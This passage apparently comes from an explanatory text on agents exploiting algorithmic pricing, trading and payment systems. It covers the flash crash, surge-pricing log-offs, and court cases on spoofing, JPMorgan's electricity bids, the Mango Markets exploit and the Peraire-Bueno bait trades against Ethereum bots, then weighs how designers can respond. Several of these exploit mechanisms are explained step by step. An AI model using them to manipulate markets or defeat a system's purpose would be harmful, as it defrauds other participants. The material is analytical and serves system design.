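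By the same calculation, the price would take about 45 rounds to rise from $35.54 to $1.73 million. If the loop began near the price of a used copy and ran once a day, it had been running unnoticed for about six weeks before Eisen's colleague went to buy the book.

Each rule makes some sense on its own. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its competitor. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Lu quotes Eisen's guess that bordeebook didn't own a copy. It may have relied on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer, and charged enough to cover buying a copy from another seller.

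The prices grow without limit when the product of the two multipliers is above 1, much as the bank's predictions did when borrowers' defaults responded too strongly to them. If bordeebook had used 1.001, the product would have been 0.9993, and the price would have halved in a little under three years. A price cap in either program would also have stopped the rise.

On 18 April profnath noticed the price and cut it, and Adweek reports that it then fell below $1,000. The loop was easy to spot because it raised the price so quickly. If the product of the two sellers' multipliers had been 1.0002, the price would have risen by about 8% a year, and shoppers would probably have attributed the increase to inflation.

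### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Detecting slow increases of this kind requires a statistical study. The best-known field study of pricing algorithms, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), examined petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The researchers had detailed price records but didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for structural breaks, which are lasting changes in a station's pricing habits, such as how often it changed its price. Most of the breaks they found came at about the time the software became available.

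A designer might use this same kind of change detection on a population of players, but the economists wanted to know what happened to margins (price minus cost) after the change. Simply comparing stations with and without the software could mislead, because a station may buy it just when its local market is becoming more profitable. To reduce this problem, Assad and colleagues used adoption decisions made at the headquarters of each station's brand, which affect whether a station gets the software but should depend less on local conditions.

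The economists found that margins rose after adoption, but only at stations with competitors nearby. A draft by Assad and colleagues from January 2021 includes this result, and a draft by Assad and colleagues from December 2020 also reports what happened in markets with two stations:

| Market | Effect of adoption on margins |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | No increase |
| Two stations, one adopts | No increase |
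| Two stations, both adopt | Increase |

If the software had only predicted demand better, stations with no competitors should have gained too. An outside cause, such as a change in the oil price, should have affected all three kinds of market. The pattern is therefore good evidence that the software changed how stations compete. Clark and Ershov, two of the authors, conclude that it may have softened competition.

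Errors in identifying adopters would probably make the measured effect too small. If 20% of the stations identified as adopters never bought the software, and these errors were independent, only 64% of the pairs identified as joint adopters would be correctly identified. Since adoption by one station has no effect, the measured increase would be about 64% of the true one.

The study can't show why margins rose. The pricing programs may have learned not to undercut each other because it was unprofitable. Or the software may have matched every price cut within minutes, so that stations stopped making them, which is close to what the FTC alleges about Amazon's copying algorithm. The owners could have intended this, but it could also have happened without their knowledge. The evidence also came late, with the first drafts appearing about three years after the software became widely available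 and the published article after seven.

### The flash crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated and published their account as *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). *The Flash Crash* (2017), by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes that account at length.

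The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 of these contracts, each worth about $50,000, to protect itself against a fall in the value of the shares it held. It used an algorithm that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This approach is reasonable if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers.

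High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds or less, bought some of the contracts at first, but they avoid holding many and soon began selling them, often to one another. In an earlier draft of the study, Kirilenko and colleagues report that these traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts in about 15 seconds, nearly half of all trading, while their total holdings changed by only about 200. The regulators called this a "hot-potato" effect.

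The selling algorithm counted this trading as volume. Nine per cent of 27,000 is 2,430, so its rule called for about 2,400 more sales in response to trading that had absorbed about 200 contracts. More sales would then produce more trading. Let $s_t$ be the algorithm's sales in minute $t$, $B$ the trading that would happen anyway, and $k$ the number of contracts traded for each one the algorithm sells, counting every resale. Then

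$$s_{t+1}=0.09\,(B+k\,s_t)$$

If $k=5$, each extra sale leads to 0.45 more in the next minute, and sales settle at 1.8 times their level without the feedback. If $k$ is above about 11, sales keep growing until the order is finished or buyers run out. According to the draft, total trading during the crash was 14 times the size of the fund's order. This ratio is too high to use for $k$ because it includes unrelated trades, but it suggests that the feedback could have been strong.

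By 2:45:28 the price had fallen by 5.1%, and buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused trading for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed, and rose by 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. The pause covered only this market, and some individual shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from where they had started.

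Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May. They identified 16 high-frequency accounts from the first three days, then tested whether the relationship between these traders' holdings and the price changed on 6 May. It stayed the same as prices fell, but the equivalent relationship for slower market makers changed. A cascade can therefore happen while its main participants follow the same policies as the day before. A monitor that compared the fast traders with their own baseline on this measure would have detected no change, even at the worst point of the crash.

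Those policies may partly exploit slower traders. In an example from the draft, 100 buy orders remain at 1,000.00. Fast traders sell to all of them, then offer to buy at 999.75. If the price keeps falling, they buy back 100 contracts a quarter of a point cheaper, for a gain of $1,250. If it doesn't, they can usually undo the trade at the original price. Kirilenko and colleagues argue that this does little damage on a calm day but can speed up a fall that has already started. They conclude that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but didn't cause it.

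Traders noticed the crash within minutes, but regulators released preliminary findings on 18 May and their full report on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some people in the industry doubted the regulators' explanation. The data firm Nanex argued that the fund's algorithm never sold aggressively, while the economists Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were to sell at the best price available. Five years after the crash, US prosecutors charged a London trader with placing deceptive orders in the same market that day. The regulators' report had not identified this possible exploit.

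### Whether trading halts calm markets

Kirilenko and colleagues concluded from the recovery after the five-second pause that exchanges should use short pauses more often, followed by an organised reopening. The timing suggests that the pause helped, but there was no similar crash without a pause for comparison. Prices had fallen far enough to attract buyers, who might have come back anyway.

Halts can also push prices towards the level that triggers them, because some traders sell early to avoid being trapped when the market closes. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) derives it from a model in which a halt makes prices more volatile as they approach the limit. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) found some evidence of it on the Taiwan Stock Exchange, where each share had a daily price limit. Prices rose faster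 as they approached the upper limit, but the evidence for the lower limit was weak.

Two later episodes turned out very differently:

| | China, January 2016 | United States, March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| First limit | 5% fall, 15-minute halt | 7% fall, 15-minute halt |
| Next limit | 7% fall, market closes for the day | 13% fall, another 15-minute halt |
| Days on which prices reached the first limit | 2 | 4 |
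| Days on which they reached the next limit | 2 | 0 |

On both days in China, the market reached the second limit within minutes of reopening. The regulator suspended the rule after four trading days. In the United States, a working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm, though some of its members operate the rules they were judging. The US market closed 12% down on 16 March 2020, close to the next limit but short of it.

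The gap between the limits probably explains part of the difference. After the first halt in China, prices were only two percentage points from a closure that would trap sellers until the next day. In the US, the next limit was six points away and would trigger only another short halt. But the episodes also differed in their investors and in the news behind each fall, so comparing them can't isolate the cause.

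The E-mini safeguard was harder to anticipate because it triggered when a chain of automatic orders would have moved the price too far at once, rather than at a fixed daily level. It also lasted only five seconds. Traders therefore had little reason to rush to sell ahead of it. A safeguard is another rule that agents can learn, so it matters how easily they can predict when it will trigger and what they lose if it does.

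### Drivers who log off together

Ride-hailing companies such as Uber raise fares when passengers outnumber the drivers available nearby. This surge pricing is meant to attract more drivers, but drivers can also create a surge by making themselves look scarce.

Suppose 20 drivers are waiting at an airport for 12 passengers. At the normal fare of $20, each driver has a 60% chance of a ride and so expects to earn $12. If one driver logs off, the app still shows 19 drivers for 12 passengers, so the fare doesn't change and that driver loses the chance of a ride. If all 20 log off until the fare reaches $30 and then return, each expects to earn $18. The drivers can exploit the policy only by acting together, like the four owners of power plants who schedule their outages for the same week.

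The arrangement is also fragile, because a driver who secretly stays logged in while the others are off is certain to get a ride at $20 or more, which is better than an expected $18. Drivers who wait in the same car park may find it easier to cooperate because they can see who is cheating.

In a study reported in 2017, Möhlmann and Zalmanson interviewed Uber drivers in London and New York and read posts on a drivers' forum, where some drivers urged others to stay offline until fares rose. Uber replied that the behaviour was neither widespread nor allowed, and that the company had technical safeguards against it. In 2019 the television station WJLA found drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, switching off their apps together as flights arrived and switching them back on once fares had risen.

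These reports show that some drivers did this, and why, but not how common it was. Price data can cover far more places. *Anomalous Supply Shortages from Dynamic Pricing in On-Demand Mobility* (Schröder, Storch and colleagues, 2020) analysed fares at 137 locations in 59 urban areas. Fares rise when a plane lands whether or not drivers log off, so the researchers separated slow price changes from fast ones and looked for patterns typical of an artificial shortage. They found such patterns at some locations. In their model, drivers also have an incentive to create shortages under fairly general conditions.

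A pattern in fares is indirect evidence that drivers are coordinating their log-offs. The company records every log-off and could check whether 20 drivers left within the same minute and returned together. It would have to compare the pattern with ordinary evenings, since a few drivers log off together by chance or because a shift ends. Outsiders can't make that check, and they don't know how long drivers had been coordinating before anyone reported it.

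### What nobody noticed

| Case | Who noticed | Evidence | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Nessie | Journalists and the FTC | Former employees and company records | About nine years from the alleged start |
| The book | A customer, then one seller | Public prices | Perhaps six weeks |
| Petrol stations | Economists | Price records | About three years to the first drafts |
| Flash crash | Everyone in the market | Trading records | Minutes to notice, nearly five months for the official report |
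| Surge pricing | Researchers and a television station | Interviews, forum posts and fares | Unknown |

The delays depended as much on who held the records as on how large the effect was. Anyone could see the book's price, but a shopper who paid $22 instead of $20 had no way to know that Nessie existed. According to the draft by Kirilenko and colleagues, the CFTC ended academic access to its trading data after their first results appeared, so they couldn't estimate how much high-frequency trading cost slower traders.

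Prices alone couldn't establish intent in any of these cases. The best evidence of intent came from what people said or wrote, such as the drivers' posts. That kind of evidence will be harder to find when a learning program discovers an exploit by itself, because the program's owner may never have discussed the exploit or even known about it.

Known cases are also a poor sample of all exploits. Each was found because the price was absurd, a market crashed, people talked, or detailed records were available. A small, steady exploit known only to one firm might leave none of these signs. The number of known cases is therefore only a minimum, and the average known exploit is probably larger and cruder than the average exploit.

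A designer can estimate how many exploits it has missed by having two teams search independently. Suppose one team finds 12 exploits, the other finds 10, and 4 appear on both lists. The second team found a third of the first team's exploits, so it probably found about a third of all exploits, which suggests a total of 30. Together the teams have found 18, leaving about 12 undiscovered. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way. The estimate is too low if some exploits are hard for both teams to find, as the weakness in KataGo was for the professionals who had used the program for years.

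## Court and regulatory cases on exploiting an algorithm

Price records rarely show what an agent knew or intended. Courts and regulators can demand internal documents and question witnesses, so their cases often reveal more about what an exploiter had worked out. They also have to decide whether the exploit was lawful, and their answers have varied:

| Exploiter | What the exploiter learned | Accusation | Outcome |
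|---|---|---|---|
| Larsen and Veiby, Norway | How a broker's program moved its prices after small trades | Market manipulation | Conviction in 2010, acquittal in 2012 |
| Michael Coscia, US | How other traders react to large orders | Spoofing and commodities fraud | Conviction in 2015, upheld in 2017 |
| JPMorgan, US | Which bids trigger extra payments | Manipulation of electricity markets | $410 million settlement in 2013 |
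| Avraham Eisenberg, US | How a lending platform valued collateral | Fraud and manipulation | Conviction in 2024, overturned in 2025, under appeal |
| The Peraire-Bueno brothers, US | How trading bots pick their targets, and what a piece of software failed to check | Wire fraud and money laundering | Deadlocked jury in 2025, acquittal in 2026 |

Some of the reasons that judges and regulators gave in these five cases apply to any deployed policy, so the reasons are more useful than the outcomes. Five cases under different laws can't show how courts in general treat people who exploit algorithms.

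### Small trades against a broker's program

Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, two day traders in Norway, worked out how a program run by the American broker Timber Hill would respond to their trades by changing the share prices it quoted.

To see how small trades can be profitable, suppose a program raises its price by 0.10 after every purchase, however small. A trader buys 1,000 shares at 10.00, then makes four purchases of 10 shares each, which take the price to 10.50. The trader has spent 10,410 on 1,040 shares. Selling them all in one order at 10.50 brings in 10,920, for a profit of 510. If the price had instead moved by the same small amount for each share bought or sold, the sale would have pushed the price back down through the same levels, and the trader would have gained nothing.

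A court convicted both men of market manipulation in 2010 and gave them fines and suspended prison sentences. Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case*, a short account based on Norwegian press reports, describes the appeals. In the first, the men admitted that they had predicted the algorithm's reactions but argued that this wasn't manipulation, and they won. The prosecutors then appealed, and in 2012 the Supreme Court cleared the men by three votes to two. It found that they had acted with full transparency, and took into account expert opinion that such trades were accepted market practice.

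The court therefore judged the traders partly by what other traders considered normal. That test works in a share market with a long history, but it would be much harder to apply to a new kind of system, such as a grader of AI agents' work, because its users have had no time to develop accepted practices.

### Orders placed to be cancelled

Michael Coscia also moved prices by placing orders that other traders reacted to, but he went to prison. In 2011 he used two programs to trade futures. To buy, he had a program place a small buy order and several large sell orders. The large orders made it look as if the price was about to fall, so other traders sold to him at a lower price. The program then cancelled the large orders within a fraction of a second and did the reverse to sell at a higher price. He made about $1.4 million in ten weeks.

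This is called spoofing, and it was among the charges against the London trader accused over the 2010 flash crash. The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 US law, bans bids and offers made with the intent to cancel them before anyone accepts. The ban took effect in July 2011, a few weeks before Coscia started. A jury convicted him in 2015, and a federal appeals court upheld the verdict in *United States v. Coscia* (2017).

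Coscia argued that his large orders were real, since anyone quick enough could have accepted them, and that honest traders also cancel many orders. The appeals court replied that an honest trader places an order intending to trade if certain conditions hold, whereas Coscia designed his large orders to avoid being filled. His programmer had testified that Coscia wanted the orders to work like a decoy, and the trading records were consistent with this. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders filled about 36% of his small orders but 0.08% of his large ones.

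Larsen and Veiby carried out the trades that moved the price, so they owned the shares and could have lost money on them. Coscia moved the price with orders he never meant to carry out. This probably accounts for more of the difference in outcome than the countries do, though no court has compared the two cases.

### Bids that triggered extra payments

JPMorgan exploited a written payment rule. Regional electricity market operators choose which power plants will run, usually starting with the lowest bids. If a plant has to run but the market price doesn't cover its costs, the operator pays the difference so that the owner doesn't lose money by following instructions.

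Suppose a plant costs $4,000 an hour to run and its power sells for $3,000. An owner who bids at cost isn't selected and earns nothing. If the owner bids below zero, the operator's software selects the plant, and the payment rule then raises the owner's income to the plant's registered cost. Suppose the rule lets owners register up to twice their actual cost, to allow for uncertainty. An owner who registers $8,000 receives $3,000 from sales and $5,000 from the operator. Consumers pay the full $8,000 for power worth $3,000, and the owner makes a profit of $4,000 an hour.

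The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates these markets, found that a JPMorgan subsidiary had used 12 bidding strategies of this general kind in California and the Midwest between 2010 and 2012. California's market operator changed its payment rules in 2011 to stop some of them, but others remained. As with the repairs to KataGo, fixing one weakness did not prevent the exploiter from looking for another.

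FERC's rule against manipulation bans fraud rather than listing forbidden bids. FERC defines fraud broadly enough to include actions whose purpose is to impair, obstruct or defeat a well-functioning market. Under this definition, a bid can be unlawful even if the market's software accepts it. FERC's investigators concluded that the company knew the operators got no benefit from the inflated payments.

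In a 2013 settlement with FERC, JPMorgan's subsidiary agreed to pay a $285 million penalty and return $125 million in profits. It admitted the facts in the agreement but neither admitted nor denied breaking the rule. The settlement therefore shows how FERC interprets its rule, but a court might have interpreted it more narrowly.

### Borrowing against an inflated price

Mango Markets was a cryptocurrency platform that let users borrow against the value of their holdings. Its software calculated that value from market prices, and nobody reviewed the loans. In 2022 Avraham Eisenberg drove up the price of an asset he held there, then borrowed and withdrew about $110 million in cryptocurrency. At trial his lawyers argued that this couldn't be a crime because the platform had allowed it. They called it a "successful, legal trading strategy", according to Blockworks' *Mango Markets crypto trader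 seeks acquittal or new trial*.

A jury disagreed in April 2024 and convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud (obtaining money by deception using electronic communications). Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions in May 2025, for two different reasons.

The judge overturned the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong place. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) explains that Eisenberg wasn't in New York at the time, and that the only links to the state were one of Mango's users and a supplier to one of the trading platforms. The judge didn't find that raising the price had been lawful, though news reports that Eisenberg was "cleared" can give that impression.

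The judge did rule on the substance of the wire fraud charge. Prosecutors said that Eisenberg had implied his collateral was valuable by pressing the "borrow" button. In a passage that DL News quotes, the judge wrote that the platform measured the collateral's value itself, so Eisenberg hadn't represented anything untrue. The collateral was valuable at the prices the software used, even though Eisenberg had pushed those prices up.

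Prosecutors appealed against the ruling. In a filing of 22 December, quoted by DL News, they argue that the word "borrow" itself conveys an intent to repay. They add that Mango's user guide told borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they had repaid. If the appeals court accepts this argument, a protocol's instructions could make clicking "borrow" a promise to repay. The court does not appear to have ruled yet. At the time of the 2025 ruling, Eisenberg also faced civil suits from two federal regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, according to Digital Money Box's *Judge overturns fraud convictions in Mango Markets exploit case*.

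### Bait for trading bots

The programs exploited in the Peraire-Bueno case were themselves exploiting other people. On Ethereum, a public network for cryptocurrency transactions, anyone can see many transactions before they take effect. A "sandwich" bot looks for a large pending purchase, buys the same token just before it, and sells just after, when the purchase has raised the price. The bot's trading makes the original buyer pay more. If a bot does this to any suitable purchase, it will also do it to one placed as bait.

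Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, brothers who had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set such a trap in April 2023. They ran a validator, one of the computers that take turns adding the next batch, or block, of transactions to the record. According to BTC-Echo's *Ethereum*, the brothers placed eight bait purchases to attract bots just before their validator's turn. A flaw in intermediary software let them see the bots' intended trades early. They then built a different block that kept the bots' purchases but replaced the bait with sales. This left the bots with nearly worthless tokens, and their owners lost about $25 million in some 12 seconds.

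Federal prosecutors charged the brothers in May 2024. They dropped one count, conspiracy to receive stolen property, in May 2025, as Inner City Press (2025) reports. The remaining charges of fraud and money laundering went to trial that October. After three days of discussion the jurors were still divided, and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial on 7 November. One juror said that "finding the appropriate standard was a struggle for us", according to International Business Times UK's *MIT-Educated Brothers Walk Free as Judge Declares $25 Million Ethereum Heist Mistrial*. DL News reports that the lawyers had also disagreed about the standard, disputing whether the brothers could be guilty without knowing that their actions were illegal.

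Clarke acquitted them on 16 November 2026. Wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, meaning a false statement that matters to the person who receives it. The law firm Steptoe's summary of her opinion, *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026), says prosecutors had failed to prove one.

The brothers' acquittal is almost certainly final. In *United States v. Martin Linen Supply Co.* (1977), the US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors can't appeal when a judge acquits defendants after a jury has deadlocked, because the Constitution forbids trying someone twice for the same offence. Prosecutors can appeal the Eisenberg ruling because a jury had convicted him, so a successful appeal would only restore its verdict. Clarke relied on that ruling. If the appeals court rejects it, the brothers will stay free, but her reasoning will carry much less weight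 in later cases.

### When an action makes a false statement

None of these exploiters lied to their victims in words, so courts had to decide whether pressing a button, placing an order or signing a block amounted to a statement, whether that statement was false, and whether it influenced anyone.

| Action | Did it state anything? | Was that false? | Did it influence the other side? |
|---|---|---|---|
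| Coscia's large orders | Yes, that he was willing to trade | Yes, he meant to cancel | Yes, traders changed their prices |
| Eisenberg's request to borrow | Prosecutors say it promised repayment | Not about the collateral's value | The platform lent the money |
| The brothers' bait purchases | No promise about their place in a block | No | Yes, the bots bought |
| The brothers' invalid signature | No proven promise to publish a valid block | The block was invalid | No, the software didn't check |

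The bait purchases are the closest parallel to spoofing. In both cases, someone showed the market an order in the hope that programs would react to it, while intending something other than what the order suggested. Clarke distinguished the two by their setting. As Steptoe explains, spoofers break the rules of a regulated market, where an order gives a false appearance of supply or demand if the trader intends to cancel it. Ethereum had no comparable rules binding the brothers. The bait purchases were also real, since they took effect less than a minute later.

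This distinction is reasonable, but it depends heavily on which promise the court looks for. The bots' owners lost money because the purchases didn't happen in the expected block, so a promise that they would happen eventually was not what the owners needed. Clarke answered that expecting something, however naturally, doesn't mean someone else has promised it.

UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in alleged $25 million Ethereum fraud case* (2026) reports the ruling that the software never checked the false part of the signed message, so the falsehood didn't affect its behaviour. The missing check that made the exploit possible therefore also helped the brothers in court. Suppose a refund form has a box for customers to tick if an item is damaged, but the program pays whether or not they tick it. A false tick doesn't affect the payment, so by the same reasoning it would be hard to prosecute.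 Designers who want legal protection against false information should make sure that the policy uses the information it collects.

The victims' conduct affected what the bait could reasonably mean, though it gave the brothers no defence by itself. Prosecutors treated the bait as a deception of honest traders. In a reply quoted by BTC-Echo, the judge said that no trader who puts a transaction in the public queue would agree to be the victim of a sandwich attack. The bots' owners could therefore hardly claim that a target had promised to let them exploit it. If the victims had been ordinary buyers, the same judge might have found a promise more easily, but the lack of binding terms would still have been a problem for the prosecution.

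### The letter of a rule and its purpose

These arguments reflect a broader disagreement, in which some people hold that conduct the rules permit is legitimate even when it surprises whoever wrote them. Raymond, in *Mistrial declared for MIT-educated brothers accused of $25 million cryptocurrency heist*, quotes a defence lawyer who called the brothers' strategy "consistent with the principles at play in this very competitive trading environment". The defence also compared it to "stealing a base in baseball", according to Unchained's *mistrial declared after mev brothers accused of 25 million exploit*.

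Others hold that conduct which defeats a rule's purpose is manipulation, even if the rule's wording or the software allows it. FERC took this view of JPMorgan's bids. The prosecutors in the Peraire-Bueno case took a version of this view, arguing that people who run validators present themselves as honest and must act that way. One told the jury that lying to get people's money is forbidden "whether on the phone, online, or on Ethereum."

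A good argument for keeping to the letter is that people need to know in advance what could send them to prison. The brothers' lawyers said the prosecution was so novel that it denied them due process. Protos reports that Peter Van Valkenburgh of Coin Center, a cryptocurrency advocacy group, feared the government would "impose its own code of conduct on Ethereum validators". The DeFi Education Fund (2025), another advocacy group, also asked to file a brief in favour of acquittal.

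It can also be hard to say what a rule's purpose is, or whose purpose counts. The public queue exists so that validators can collect transactions, but sandwich bots use it to raise the prices other people pay. If defeating a system's purpose is wrong, the bots' owners may have been doing wrong as well, which makes it harder to treat them as victims.

The best argument for looking at purpose is that nobody writing a rule can foresee everything. If anything the wording allows is legitimate, the designer suffers the consequences of every mistake, and agents have good reason to search for mistakes instead of doing the work the policy was meant to reward. JPMorgan's plants could have earned money by becoming cheaper to run, but they earned it from a payment rule, at the expense of consumers who had no part in writing it.

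The baseball comparison is weaker than it looks, because baseball players can look up which deceptions are allowed, while the brothers' defence rested on the fact that Ethereum had no such rulebook. Baseball's rules provide for stealing a base, so everyone on the field expects it. They also include the balk rule, which bans certain movements a pitcher could use to deceive a runner.

The two positions conflict less than the lawyers suggested. A test of purpose is fairest when an identified body, such as FERC for electricity, applies it using a purpose published in advance, and much less fair when prosecutors infer the purpose afterwards from the design of some software. Clarke accepted that the scheme may have "frustrated the spirit" of that design, but concluded that this didn't make it fraud.

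Published rules don't remove all disagreement. Norway had a law against market manipulation when Larsen and Veiby traded, yet its judges split three to two over whether the law covered them. The US spoofing ban left less room for doubt because it described the conduct. A designer faces the same choice between a broad ban, which covers exploits nobody has thought of, and a narrow one, which agents can understand but also work around.

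### What a designer may still forbid

An acquittal means prosecutors failed to prove particular charges beyond reasonable doubt. Clarke said she wasn't deciding whether the brothers' behaviour was "right or moral", or whether it broke laws that prosecutors hadn't used. Conduct can be "reprehensible" without being fraud, and a designer needn't prove fraud to ban it. Other laws may also apply even if nobody made a false statement. The FTC's case over Project Nessie, for example, is about unfair competition.

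A designer can usually forbid an exploit through terms that agents accept before they take part. Steptoe suggests that binding terms or clearer rules might have made the Peraire-Bueno case more like ordinary spoofing. Such terms have to govern conduct. Prosecutors in that case showed the jury documents about Ethereum's software, but the judge read them as descriptions of how the software worked, not as rules for using it.

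A penalty can also leave doubt about whether the behaviour is forbidden. Ethereum automatically excluded the brothers' validator from the network and fined it about one ether, then worth less than $2,000 and under a ten-thousandth of what they took. According to DL News, Clarke asked about this penalty at a hearing in 2026. She eventually found that prosecutors hadn't shown a validator's signature to be a promise of a valid block, since it could equally be a commitment to propose the block or pay the penalty. A designer who only sets a charge for some behaviour may therefore find that a court, like the agents, treats the charge as a price. The designer could remove much of the doubt by stating that the behaviour is forbidden and that the penalty doesn't make it acceptable.

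A designer can also write a rule that doesn't depend on intent. Prosecutors could prove Coscia's intent partly because he had told a programmer what he wanted, but there may be no such evidence when a program finds a trick by itself. An exchange could limit how often a trader cancels large orders within a second. This limit would be easy to check and would apply to both people and programs, but it would also catch some honest traders who cancel because prices have moved.

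The law sometimes limits what a designer may forbid. In blackjack, the dealer follows a fixed policy, drawing cards up to a set total and then stopping. Card counters track which cards have been dealt and bet more when the remaining ones favour them. They deceive nobody and break no rule of the game, but Nevada casinos may still refuse to let them play. In New Jersey, the state's Supreme Court ruled in *Uston v. Resorts International Hotel* (1982) that a casino couldn't exclude a card counter on its own authority, because the state's casino regulator controlled the rules of the game and hadn't approved such a ban. A New Jersey casino that wanted to stop losing to counters had to change the game within those rules, for instance by using more decks, which affected every player at the table.

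## Welfare analysis: which responses by the designer are acceptable

Nearly any change to a policy also affects agents who have done nothing wrong, so a designer may hesitate to stop an exploit even when the law allows it. The designer can tolerate the exploit, add a rule that blocks only that exploit, retrain the policy, or randomise some of its decisions. It can also limit how much any agent does or takes in a given time, sanction the agents it suspects, or exclude them. To compare these responses, the designer can ask whether each one opens a larger weakness, how much it harms agents who did not exploit the policy, which of those agents it harms, and whether it will still work after the population adapts.

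| Response | Larger weakness? | Cost to agents who did not exploit | Who bears most of it | After the next adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerate | No | Small while exploiters are few | Those who compete with exploiters | Fails if the exploit spreads |
| Patch | Sometimes | Small if only exploiters do what it stops | Anyone who does the same thing innocently | Agents may find a variation |
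| Retrain | Possibly | Depends on what the new policy demands | Those who find it expensive to meet | Unknown until someone attacks it |
| Randomise | Not if done well | Similar agents get different results | Borderline cases | Fails if agents can keep trying |
| Limit | Rarely | Delay | Heavy but honest users | Fails if agents can open more accounts |
| Sanction | If agents can misuse it | Penalties for false alarms | Those with unusual habits | Fails if exploiters can return under new names |
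| Exclude | If agents can misuse it | Loss of all access | Those least able to appeal | As for sanctions |

Tolerating an exploit is often reasonable at first. The rock-paper-scissors program loses little when only a few players use paper to exploit it, but the loss grows as the trick spreads. A designer who tolerates an exploit should therefore decide in advance how common it may become. In the simulated economy of Zheng and colleagues, a tax schedule that people could game still produced higher welfare than the alternatives.

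Patches vary considerably in how much they burden people who aren't exploiting the policy. If the lender that checks card balances on statement day switches to the average balance over the month, borrowing from a friend for one day hardly helps, and an applicant whose balance is always low notices no difference. But a patch can fail quickly, as the repairs to KataGo did when a retrained adversary found variations on the original attack.

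### Answering an exploiter without becoming exploitable

If the designer responds to players who always play paper by switching the program to scissors in every game, the gain lasts only until those players adapt. At first, the program wins a point a game from them and still averages zero against the 90% who play at random, so it gains 0.1 a game overall. Once the paper players learn to play rock, the program loses 0.1 a game, four times its original loss, and its exploitability has risen from 0.25 to 1. Playing each move a third of the time would have stopped the original loss without creating a new weakness.

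Opponents can punish an excessive response with only a small change in play. In an example from The Skeptic's *How to play Rock, Paper, Scissors optimally*, someone who always plays paper loses an average of £0.10 a game to an opponent who plays scissors 40% of the time and rock and paper 30% each.

The designer may also be wrong about how an opponent plays. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* that a best response to an estimated opponent is vulnerable to errors in the estimate. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) add in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* that an opponent may deliberately mislead the program. In rock-paper-scissors, a player could lose a few low-stakes games with paper to lure the program into playing scissors, then switch to rock when the stakes are higher.

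Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm once conjectured that no program could exploit an opponent without risking some of what equilibrium play guarantees. They disproved this themselves in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015). Their method, as Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, describe it, lets a program depart from equilibrium only as far as its opponent's past mistakes have paid for. The program keeps an account $k$ of these "gifts", starting at zero:

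$$k_{t+1}=k_t+u_D(\pi_t,a_t)-v_D$$

Here $u_D(\pi_t,a_t)$ is what the program's policy in round $t$ earns on average against the opponent's move $a_t$, and $v_D$ is what the program can guarantee by equilibrium play. Because the account uses the average, a lucky win doesn't count as a gift. The program may play a riskier policy only if its exploitability is at most $k_t$.

There are no gifts in plain rock-paper-scissors, because every move averages zero against a program that plays all three equally. Such a program can therefore never safely switch to scissors to exploit an opponent who plays paper. This changes if a player who runs out of time forfeits a point. When the opponent forfeits once, the program gains a reserve of one point, which it can risk on one game of scissors. If the opponent plays rock, the program loses that point and returns to equal play, no worse off than if nobody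 had made a mistake. If the opponent plays paper, the reserve grows to two points and the program can continue.

This method starts from an exact equilibrium, which designers can rarely compute for large games. Jeary and Turrini replace $v_D$ with the existing policy's worst possible average result. For the program that favours rock, this is −0.25 a game, which is what it gets against an opponent who always plays paper. The account therefore never grows against that opponent, and the program can't retaliate. Against someone who plays at random, the account grows by 0.25 a game. The method thus tends to take from agents who make mistakes, most of whom are innocent, and does nothing about an agent who exploits the policy perfectly. It's a good limit on retaliation, but a designer who can find a less exploitable policy should normally switch to it.

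In games where both sides can gain, the designer can aim for a fair division. DiGiovanni and Tewari (2021), in *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games*, propose an algorithm that responds to evidence of exploitation by switching to a policy that enforces a fair outcome, so the opponent has no incentive to exploit it. Enforcement can hurt both sides, though. In the earlier example of two cars at a narrow bridge, taking turns gives each car 1.5 on average, while a driver who always goes first gets 2 against a car that always waits. To make taking turns equally attractive, the waiting car would have to go anyway in one meeting out of 24, and each time both cars would crash and lose 10.

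### What a stricter rule costs qualified people

Raising a threshold can also hurt people who never meant to exploit anything. In the earlier lending example, acceptance is worth 1, raising a score costs 5 per unit, and a threshold of 0.8 accepts exactly the qualified applicants (those with true scores of 0.6 or more) if everyone games the score. But an applicant with a true score of 0.7, who used to pass without effort, must now spend 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 to be accepted, even though she was already qualified.

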